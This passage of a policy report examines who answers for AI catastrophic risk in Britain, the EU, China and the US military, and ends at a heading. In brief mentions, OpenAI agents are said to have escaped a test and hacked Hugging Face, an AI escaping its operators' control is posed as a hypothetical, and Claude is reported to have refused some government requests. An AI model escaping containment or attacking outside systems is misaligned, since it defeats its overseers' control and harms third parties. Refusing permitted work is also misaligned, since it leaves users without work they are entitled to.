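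Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, sent Narayan much more precise questions after OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements covered such incidents, whether he thought them adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. She gave him two weeks to reply and promised to publish his answer. If the minister replied that the requirements were adequate, he would be on record as having considered the danger and accepted it.

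In principle, ministerial responsibility covers a failure to foresee danger. Lord Carrington resigned as foreign secretary in 1982, with two of his junior ministers, after Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands took his department by surprise. An official inquiry under Lord Franks later concluded that the government could not have foreseen the invasion and did not deserve blame for it. The case shows that a minister can lose office for failing to foresee a danger, but it is a poor model for judging foresight because Carrington resigned months before anyone properly examined what he could have known.

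Civil servants are rarely personally accountable to Parliament. The main exception is the accounting officer, usually the permanent secretary, who is a department's most senior civil servant. The Treasury appoints the accounting officer, who is personally responsible to Parliament for the department's spending. In DSIT's statement, its permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, wrote that she was "personally responsible for safeguarding all public funds" in the department's care. The heads of many public bodies have a similar duty for their own budgets.

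The Treasury's handbook, *Managing Public Money*, sets four tests for spending: it must be lawful and within Parliament's authority, meet proper standards of conduct, give good value, and be feasible. The National Audit Office, which works for Parliament, audits the accounts and investigates value for money. The Commons Public Accounts Committee then questions the accounting officer in public. An accounting officer who thinks a minister's plan fails one of the tests must object, and can go ahead only if the minister gives a written direction. The minister is then responsible for the decision, and the auditors receive a copy of the direction.

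Very few government arrangements identify a responsible individual so clearly. But the duty concerns public money, and an official can miss a catastrophic danger without misspending any. The November Budget put £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. If AISI spent its share lawfully and efficiently on tests for hacking, its accounts would be in order even if the worst danger in a new model was its ability to design pathogens. If an official decided not to test at all, the auditors might have no transaction to examine.

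A value-for-money study could come closer to assessing foresight by examining whether the testing programme produced usable warnings. Even then, the accounting officer would be explaining how well the department ran a programme that ministers had chosen. DSIT's statement made its directors general (the rank below permanent secretary) "ultimately accountable for risk management", but within an internal system of risk registers and departmental committees. It gave them no separate duty to explain to Parliament a risk that they had failed to register.

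The written direction would be worth copying for warnings about AI, where no such rule exists. If AISI's director could demand one whenever a minister declined to act on a serious finding, a dated document would show who had accepted the risk.

### The European Union's division of powers

The AI Act, a 2024 EU law, divides enforcement between the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the member states. The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It does this through the AI Office, part of its directorate for digital policy. National authorities supervise most systems built with AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. If the same company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office can supervise both.

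If a hospital's diagnostic system fails because of a fault in the underlying model, a national authority could investigate the system while the AI Office investigated the model. The Act requires them to cooperate, and a board with one representative from each member state coordinates their work, but each might still wait for the other to act. The Act does not cover military or national security uses.

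The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations), and the Commission can designate others. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents, but they don't need a licence to release them.

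Article 90 provides for a formal warning, called a "qualified alert", from a scientific panel of independent experts. It works in these steps:

1. The panel suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk.
2. It sends the AI Office a reasoned alert, with the relevant facts and a point of contact at the developer.
3. The Commission informs the board of member states and may then use its powers to investigate. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary.
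4. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Act calls this last measure a request, but a developer that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So the Commission has a legal means of getting a model withdrawn on the basis of a test result, which British ministers and American officials lack.

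An Article 90 alert would be very useful to anyone investigating a disaster, because it would show what the experts knew and when they told the Commission. The Commission "may" use its powers in response, but Article 90 sets no deadline for deciding and doesn't require the Commission to publish the alert. In the water utility example, the panel could send its alert two weeks before the release, and the Commission could still be reading the developer's documents when the model came out.

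The duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office relied on cooperation, helped by a voluntary code of practice that most leading developers signed and Meta refused to sign. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how it uses them. Its record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests it will move slowly: it opened formal proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. Developers would release several generations of frontier models during an investigation that long.

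### Who can question the Commission?

The Commission answers to several forums, and none of them is well suited to asking why it failed to act on a warning.

The European Parliament can question commissioners and can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote of censure. It cannot dismiss an individual commissioner, but it can ask the Commission's president to do so, and the president must either comply or explain the refusal. Parliament came closest to dismissing a Commission in 1999, when Jacques Santer's Commission resigned after a committee of independent experts reported on fraud and mismanagement. The experts had found it difficult to identify anyone with even the slightest sense of responsibility. A missed alert about one AI model would have to be very serious before Parliament dismissed every commissioner, including those with no role in AI.

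The Court of Justice can annul the Commission's decisions and cancel or change its fines. A developer whose model the Commission restricts will certainly have standing to bring a case. Someone who fears harm from a model that the Commission has left alone will find it much harder to bring one. The treaties allow actions for failure to act, but private parties can bring them only in narrow circumstances, and the word "may" in Article 90 gives the Commission a good defence even against a member state. The Commission's lawyers therefore have more reason to worry about restricting a safe model than about leaving a dangerous one on the market.

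The European Court of Auditors examines spending and performance and, like Britain's auditors, could ask whether the AI Office had enough staff and used them well. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates maladministration, including unexplained delay and refusals to release documents, so she might be the best person to ask what became of an alert. Her findings do not bind the Commission. In November 2025 she found maladministration in the way the Commission had rushed out several legislative proposals, but the Commission did not have to withdraw them.

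The head of the AI Office is a civil servant who answers to superiors within the Commission. If the office mishandled an alert, a commissioner would explain the failure in public, and the officials who had read the alert would probably face no personal consequences beyond an uncomfortable performance review.

### China's party and state bodies

In China, the Communist Party makes the most important decisions. Its Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, sets policy for the internet and much of AI. The commission's office is also a state regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology deals with the AI industry and many of its standards, the Ministry of Science and Technology with research ethics, and the Ministry of Public Security with cybercrime.

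China's Cyberspace Administration has more control over releases than any body in Britain or the United States. Under rules issued in 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The assessments include close scrutiny of political content. The rules do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so a dangerous model in a laboratory could fall entirely outside this control.

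China's national emergency plan of February 2025 includes AI security among the risks for which officials should prepare. More detailed instructions are in separate plans for particular kinds of emergency, and the cybersecurity plan makes the Cyberspace Administration the coordinator. It would therefore be the obvious body to lead the response to an AI emergency that began as a hack, while one that began with a pathogen would more likely go to the health authorities. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits "the state" to strengthening the monitoring and assessment of AI risks and the supervision of AI safety. Because the clause gives this duty to the state as a whole, it does little to show which official has failed if the monitoring is poor.

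A 2018 Chinese rule on workplace safety makes the Communist Party secretary and the head of government in each area jointly responsible for preventing accidents. Each is a "first responsible person", and every other leader is responsible for safety within their own field. Officials call this principle "party and government share responsibility, one post has two duties". Before Xi promoted it in 2013, a mayor might be punished for an accident while the party secretary, who had more power, was not.

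Party rules from 2017 apply a similar idea to cybersecurity. The head of each party committee is the first responsible person, and the leader in charge of cybersecurity is directly responsible. Superiors would probably use these rules after a serious AI-assisted attack. The rules are less certain to cover a failure to prepare for loss of control, because they were written with hacked websites and leaked data in mind.

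Officials in this system answer to the level above them. Party discipline inspectors investigate them, superiors demote or dismiss them, and prosecutors can charge them with dereliction of duty. Voters cannot remove these leaders, and journalists have limited freedom to ask about them. Officials therefore have much stronger reasons to satisfy the people above them than to inform anyone else.

### The Tianjin explosion

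On 12 August 2015, chemicals caught fire in a warehouse at the port of Tianjin, in northern China, and set off two explosions that left 173 people dead or missing, most of them firefighters and police. The warehouse's owner, Ruihai International Logistics, had stored dangerous material in far larger amounts than the rules allowed, too close to homes, and had operated for months without the proper licence. Investigators found that officials in several agencies had approved the site improperly or failed to inspect it.

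In November 2016, courts sentenced 49 people, including 25 officials. The officials received prison terms of up to seven years, mostly for dereliction of duty or abuse of power, and some had also taken bribes. The company's chairman received a suspended death sentence. The State Council, China's cabinet, had also recommended penalties or reprimands for 123 others, including five at the level of provincial leader or deputy minister.

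Neither Britain nor the EU has ever punished officials on this scale over a technological risk. Many of those convicted had signed a bad approval or neglected an inspection, so the courts were punishing people for their conduct, not simply for holding office. An inspector could have discovered that conduct a year earlier, but the authorities began the prosecutions only after the port had blown up.

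Fear of prison gives port officials elsewhere a good reason to look inside warehouses, and the shared responsibility rule gives party secretaries a reason to ask whether they have. But in March 2019 an explosion at a chemical plant in Xiangshui, in Jiangsu province, killed 78 people, and investigators again found illegal storage and negligent supervision. The explosion shows that the punishments had not solved the problem, although one disaster can't show that they had no effect.

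An earlier Chinese scheme provides better evidence. From 2004, the central government gave each province ceilings for accidental deaths, and exceeding them hurt officials' chances of promotion. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) found that reported deaths clustered just below the ceilings, which suggests that officials were adjusting the figures. Reported deaths fell more in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives. The pressure may therefore have saved lives, but the evidence for this depends on figures that officials had a reason to falsify.

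Concealment can cause deaths more directly. After an explosion trapped 22 miners in a gold mine in Qixia, in Shandong province, in January 2021, higher authorities received no report for about 30 hours. The province dismissed Qixia's party secretary and mayor over the delay. Beijing punishes cover-ups, but only those it discovers, and an official who already expects the accident to ruin them has little more to lose by hiding it.

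Punishment from above probably improves precautions against familiar dangers, such as chemicals that inspectors can count and measure. With unfamiliar dangers, it seems more likely to encourage officials to hide problems, because reporting a strange result creates a record that they knew about it. If an AI system briefly escaped its operators' control in a laboratory, it might injure nobody and leave nothing for people nearby to film, so an official afraid of punishment could hide it far more easily than a fire at a port.

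## Who answers for military decisions about AI?

Decisions should be easier to trace to a person in an army than in a civilian ministry, because officers sign orders, every unit has a commander, and military law can punish neglect of duty. But in the United States, at least five senior officials have a formal part in deciding whether the military may use a weapon that chooses its own targets.

### Who signs for an autonomous weapon

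The main rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban such weapons or specify what levels are appropriate. A commentary from the think tank CSIS, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, pointed out that the 2012 version never required a "human in the loop". The phrase does not appear in the 2023 version either.

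Suppose the Army wants a drone that circles over a battlefield and attacks whatever it classifies as a missile launcher, without asking anyone.

| Stage | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| At the outset | The Army, which can ask a working group for advice | Whether the drone needs senior review |
| Before formal development | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Whether the design allows human judgment, limits the time and area of attacks, and has a proper test plan |
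| Before fielding | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Whether tests and training were adequate, and whether operators can switch the drone off |
| In urgent military need | Deputy secretary of defense | Whether to waive the senior review |
| In use | The combatant commander, and everyone who authorises, directs or operates the drone | Whether a particular use is lawful and within what the reviewers approved |

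All three reviewers must approve at each review, so any one of them can stop the drone. No official has a comparable veto over the release of a frontier model. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also leads on AI incidents for the Super Intelligence Force, so he could have to handle an incident involving a weapon he had approved.

Many weapons don't need the senior review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming missiles or drones, and non-lethal devices, such as jammers, that act only on equipment. The semi-autonomous exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, and Just Security notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". If the Army's drone had a button for approving each target,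 the Army could skip the review, but a commander who later wanted to use the drone without the button would need senior approval.

The directive does not apply to cyber weapons or to systems that are not weapons, such as software that recommends targets to an officer. The cyber exclusion probably matters most for catastrophic risk. An AI agent built to shut down a country's power grid would not need the signatures required for a drone built to destroy one truck, although other rules govern cyber operations.

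It is hard to tell how well the review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it, and when asked in January 2023, an official would not discuss individual weapons. Human Rights Watch also asked who decides whether a weapon needs review. The directive requires a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt, but does not require the record to be published.

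The waiver has few limits. Any of the reviewers can request one, and the directive sets no time limit on it. Congress does have some oversight of these decisions. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress each year on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

Once the drone is in the field, combatant commanders (the officers in charge of a region or a type of operation) must use it with "appropriate care". They must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and keep to the conditions under which the weapon was tested and approved. If a commander sends the drone into a city after the Army tested it only in open desert, he has broken a fairly clear rule. It is less clear who is at fault if he follows every condition and the drone hits a bus. The directive calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting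 mission objectives" but gives no figure.

### Pressure to approve faster

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. DefenseScoop (2026) reported a 90-day deadline, which fell in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the revision, which may change or remove the approvals in the 2023 version. In a letter to Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a rushed revision would shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment, and asked what the department would do to reduce these risks.

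According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon approved an unannounced revision to its doctrine on choosing targets in April that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Nothing in Directive 3000.09 requires this, though it may describe current practice accurately.

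Hegseth has also changed the incentives of the people who approve equipment. In September he signed a memo on defences against drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo requires each approval hurdle to have a named owner and a deadline, and anyone who rejects a request to sign an explanation. This is good practice for accountability, but ExecutiveGov mentions no similar rule for approvals. Officials who must justify refusals but not approvals will probably refuse less often.

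Reviewers also depend on the people who build the systems. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to judge the rest. But the division that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the others.

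A new command could both develop these weapons and use them. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, to be led by a four-star officer, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Pentagon wants to establish it by October 2027 and will ask Congress to give it "acquisition and service-like authorities". The 2023 directive assigns a weapon developer's duties mostly to the armed services. Special Operations Command is the only combatant command to which it assigns them. If Congress agrees to the request, someone will have to specify which of these duties the new commander holds.

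### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Directive 3000.09 deals with one weapon at a time. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the secretary to form an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 to consider AI systems that don't exist yet. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gives the text.

The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair the committee. Its other members include:

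- the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau
- the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance
- the chief digital and AI officer

The list omits the under secretary for policy, who oversees Directive 3000.09, though the secretary can add other representatives.

The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any in existence, including artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work). It must also forecast how such systems might develop and how adversaries might use them, and assess how commanders would keep control and whether people could override the AI.

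The law requires the committee to meet at least every three months, but there appears to be no public record of whether it has. Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth in March to stress the committee's importance (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). The committee's report is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The law makes the deputy secretary personally responsible for submitting the report to the defence committees of Congress, so they will know whom to summon if it does not arrive. They should do so promptly, because the committee's mandate expires at the end of 2027.

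### Nuclear launch decisions

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and the order needs nobody else's consent. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress then made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions.

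These commitments rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but they offer less protection against errors in the information a machine provides. If warning software wrongly reported an attack, a president with a few minutes to decide could start a war by mistake without violating the policy. The 2025 act does not name an official who must certify that the use of AI complies with the policy.

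### Command responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be held responsible for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court requires prosecutors to show that the commander had effective control over the troops, knew or "should have known" of the crimes, and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to stop them or have them investigated.

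The "should have known" standard prevents a commander from escaping blame by not asking. Courts have applied it unevenly. After the Second World War, an American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita over his troops' atrocities in the Philippines, although the prosecution had not proved that he ordered or knew of them. In 1971, at the court-martial of Captain Ernest Medina over the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam, the judge told the jury that Medina was guilty only if he actually knew what his men were doing. The jury acquitted him. The United States has not joined the International Criminal Court, and American prosecutors would more likely charge an officer with dereliction of duty.

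If the Army's drone had mistaken buses for missile launchers in tests, a commander who read the results and still used it beside a busy road should have known the danger. But command responsibility also requires a crime by a subordinate. The drone is equipment and cannot commit a crime, and an operator who followed his training and reasonably trusted the drone probably hasn't committed one either. In that case the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for, though a prosecutor could still accuse him of launching a reckless attack himself. The doctrine is therefore much more useful against officers who tolerate atrocities than in cases where an AI system makes a mistake that nobody wanted.

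### Sparrow's argument that nobody is to blame

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thought that this gap was reason enough not to use autonomous weapons. His article *Killer Robots* (2007) argues roughly as follows:

1. Killing in war can be just only if someone can fairly take responsibility for each death. Sparrow thinks we owe this even to enemies.
2. A truly autonomous weapon chooses targets for reasons that come from its own learning, so the people who build and use it can't fully predict or control its choices.
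3. It is unfair to blame the programmers for those choices, especially if they warned that the weapon might attack the wrong targets.
4. It is unfair to blame the commander, who sent the weapon into battle but did not choose the target.
5. Blaming the weapon makes no sense, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
6. Nobody can fairly take responsibility, and it is therefore wrong to use the weapon.

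Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but not independent enough to be responsible for what they do.

Most of Sparrow's critics reject the fourth premise. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells may land in the wrong place, and we hold him responsible for taking that risk. Sparrow had considered this comparison, but he thought that a shell goes astray by accident, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses its victim, so treating it like a shell means no longer taking its autonomy seriously. Even so, a commander who could predict what the weapon would do is responsible for the result, and one who couldn't can be blamed for releasing something so unpredictable among civilians. Critics who argue this way concede that using such a weapon would often be wrong, but they think someone would be at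 fault.

Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), assigns responsibility across the chain of command, including the civilians who decide what soldiers and machines may do. Directive 3000.09 makes that responsibility easier to trace by naming the officials who approve a weapon. A committee can ask an under secretary why he accepted a particular test, even if he could not have foreseen that a drone would hit a particular bus.

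Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) accepts that an autonomous weapon might do something terrible without anyone acting recklessly, and proposes that the state pay for the harm, as companies pay for some accidents that were nobody's fault. This liability would help the victims' families and give governments a reason to buy safer weapons, but it would not make any official accountable.

The replies refute Sparrow's conclusion that nobody can be responsible, at least in most realistic cases. They don't resolve the case in which capable people tested the drone properly, used it carefully and still killed a busload of civilians. Sparrow finds that intolerable, but a bomb with a hidden manufacturing fault can also kill people without anyone having done wrong, and few would conclude that all bombs are therefore unjust. His second premise is stronger now than in 2007, because the developers of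 frontier models can't reliably predict what their models will do. The decision to field a weapon therefore matters more, since it may be the last one a person makes knowing what they are choosing.

### Six missiles and a white Toyota

Whether anyone makes these officials answer is another matter, and two American cases went very different ways.

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without noticing that they carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew to Louisiana the next day. For about 36 hours, nobody realised that the warheads were missing. In March 2008, the Pentagon discovered that the military had also shipped fuses for nuclear missiles to Taiwan, which had ordered helicopter batteries. Nobody was hurt in either case.

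Defense Secretary Robert Gates asked Admiral Kirkland Donald to investigate. Donald found that the Air Force's nuclear standards had been declining for years and that its leaders had not corrected the problem. In June 2008, Gates forced out the Air Force's civilian head, Michael Wynne, and its top general, Michael Moseley. The Air Force had already removed several commanders over the flight, and it later disciplined 15 officers over the fuses, including six generals.

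On 29 August 2021, an American drone crew fired a missile at a Toyota in Kabul. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the city's airport, and analysts who had followed the car for about eight hours believed it carried another bomb. The missile killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organisation, and nine members of his family, including seven children. General Mark Milley, the country's top officer, at first called the strike "righteous", and the Pentagon admitted the mistake only after journalists had exposed flaws in its account.

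The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, found errors of execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, but no violation of law. He left discipline to commanders. Two generals, including the head of the command that carried out the strike, recommended no punishment, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice.

The difference comes partly from the kind of rule involved, not from the number of deaths. The procedures for handling nuclear weapons leave little to judgment. Somebody had to check each missile, and nobody did. Under the law on strikes, the test is whether the people involved made a reasonable decision with the information they had, and in Kabul an investigator could find something to excuse in almost every step. Analysts, drone crews and commanders each made a mistake that seemed too small to punish, an example of the problem of many hands.

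Who did the judging also mattered. Gates chose an investigator from outside the Air Force and decided the leaders' fate himself, whereas the generals who advised Austin were deciding whether their own people had done wrong. The Air Force's leaders had had years to notice the decline, while the Kabul crew had only hours and feared another bombing. Gates had also quarrelled with Wynne and Moseley over fighter jets and drones, so the nuclear errors may not have been his only reason for wanting them gone.

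If the military used AI in a mistaken strike, the case would probably end as the Kabul strike did, with no one punished. The officer would say he had relied on the software, the developer would say the software gave only a probability, and the analyst would say there was no time to check. Accountability for decisions made before a strike, such as whether to test the software, could work more like accountability for handling nuclear weapons. Whether the Army ran a required test or anyone signed a waiver has a yes or no answer, and an inspector can check it before anyone has died.

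### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth told his department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using, refused to drop its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, a designation that lets the Pentagon remove its products and bar contractors from using them in defence work.

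The Pentagon argues that commanders have to know a model will do a lawful task when they need it. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that favours this view, notes that, according to the court record, Claude refused some government requests, including ones about threat assessments. There is also a democratic argument, because voters can remove a government but have no say over who runs Anthropic.

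Anthropic argued that today's frontier models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatens Americans' privacy. It also accused the government of punishing it for its opinions. Seventeen former national security officials supported the company in court. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, four days after announcing it, which the officials described as "conclusion first and justification later," according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

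The courts have split because the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the designation made under a law that defines such a risk narrowly, as an adversary that might sabotage or subvert government systems. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a law that covers "any person" who could disrupt a system. The majority based its decision on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation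 of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

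If the September ruling stands, a company can still decline a contract, but it risks exclusion if it insists on limits that the Pentagon dislikes. The limits would then come from the law, which says little about autonomous weapons in particular, and from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Congress could set firmer limits. A Senate panel has approved rules on autonomous weapons, but they are not yet law.

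If the Pentagon won, it would also take on more of the responsibility. One of its suppliers has publicly told it that current models are not fit to choose targets on their own. If an under secretary approves a weapon that relies on such a model to do so, and the weapon kills the wrong people, he will struggle to argue that he could not have known about the risk.

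## Who has to see the danger coming, and what happens to a warning?

An official who has received a clear warning can't easily plead ignorance later, so accountability depends a good deal on whether warnings arrive. A government can make it someone's job to look for a danger, estimate how bad it might be and tell an official who has the power to act, though nobody can have a duty to predict the future correctly. Britain created a job like this in 2023, when *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the new institute the mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI.

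### Five steps

A warning has to get through five steps to do any good:

1. Detection. Someone notices the danger. This fails if nobody is looking, or if the tests measure something else.
2. Transmission. The finding travels to someone who can act on it. Secrecy and slow clearance can stop it, and so can caution, because each office that handles a memo may soften whatever looks alarmist or unsettled.
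3. Receipt. An official with power over the matter reads the warning and understands it. A minister with an evening's worth of papers may see only a summary that leaves out the worst possibility.
4. Decision. The official acts, chooses to wait or accepts the risk. This step often fails because nobody decides anything and the deadline passes.
5. Recorded reply. The official tells the sender in writing what they decided and why. Few rules require this, so it is easy to skip.

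The memo about the water utility did not get through. If the head of the testing agency had been entitled to a reply within a week, he would have known to call when none came.

A written reply also helps a forum later distinguish an official who considered a warning and rejected it, perhaps reasonably, from one who never read it. But the reply has to address the warning itself. In a Commons exchange in May 2026, an MP asked whether voluntary commitments through AISI were enough, given scientists' warnings that AI could threaten human existence. The minister began by pointing to existing rules on AI at the point of use and to new powers over unregulated chatbots. Neither would do much about a dangerous model that a company had not yet released.

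### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of a warning that failed. American officials had plenty of evidence before Japan attacked Hawaii on 7 December 1941. Ten days earlier, Washington had warned its commanders there that war might be close. General Walter Short thought the main danger was sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together to make them easier to guard, which left them easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack, two radar operators detected a large formation of aircraft approaching. The lieutenant they telephoned was expecting American bombers from California and told them not to worry. Washington sent a last warning by commercial telegram, which reached Short after the attack.

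American codebreakers had also been reading Japan's diplomatic messages. In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the harbour into areas and report which ships lay in each. The request was harder to recognise as a warning then than it is now, because Tokyo was asking its agents about ships in other ports too, and a great deal of evidence pointed to an attack in Southeast Asia, which also took place.

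Wohlstetter used "signal" for evidence of the danger that actually arrives and "noise" for evidence that points elsewhere or nowhere. Before an event, nobody can be certain which is which. Afterwards, the signals stand out because everyone knows what to look for, and hindsight bias makes them seem even clearer. She thought the Americans had failed because they had too much irrelevant material, not because they lacked relevant material.

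Her distinction gives officials who deal with AI a real defence. They hear conflicting views from testers, academics, companies and departing employees. A company that calls its own model dangerous may be sincere, or it may be advertising the model's power. A committee that asks why a minister ignored a report should therefore ask to see what else she had received that week.

But the defence is weaker when the warning comes from the body the government set up to provide warnings, and weaker still when the precaution would have been easy. General Short didn't need to be sure of an air raid to spread his aircraft out. Officials can also reduce the noise by deciding in advance which test results will oblige them to act. Wohlstetter herself concluded that governments have to make plans that work without certainty, because she didn't expect better intelligence to solve the problem.

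### A duty to report to Congress

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 as part of the annual defence act. The law requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of events that could seriously set back civilisation around the world. The assessment must cover the risks over the next 30 years from pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and emerging technologies. The secretary had to report to Congress within a year and must do so every ten years after that.

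The Act also requires the secretary to add an annex to federal emergency plans, setting out how the government would meet civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. The department must test this strategy in an exercise within a year of adding the annex.

The department gave the assessment to a research centre that the think tank RAND runs for it. Willis and colleagues published *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. They expected the risk from AI to grow over the coming decade, along with the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They thought AI could make those other catastrophes more likely or more severe. They also thought it could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and might eventually leave people without real control over their own affairs. But they considered the size of the risk from AI very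 uncertain. They recommended more research, and plans that allow for the uncertainty it can't remove.

Very little seems to have come of this. There is no public sign of the annex, and the deadline for the exercise depends on it, so a department can avoid holding the exercise by not writing the annex. The executive order of June 2026 gave FEMA no task concerning AI. In October the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a new study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. The next assessment under the Act is not due until about 2033, and companies will have released many generations of frontier models by then.

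The Act covers detecting and reporting danger fairly well, since it specifies who must look for it and which committees must be told. But it doesn't require anyone to reply to the findings. A secretary satisfies the reporting clause by sending Congress the report, however alarming its conclusions.

An assessment that calls a risk very uncertain is hard to act on, but the officials who read it could still have taken some cheap precautions. For example, they could have decided which agency would take charge if an AI system disabled hospitals in several states, and then rehearsed the response.

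### Three British registers

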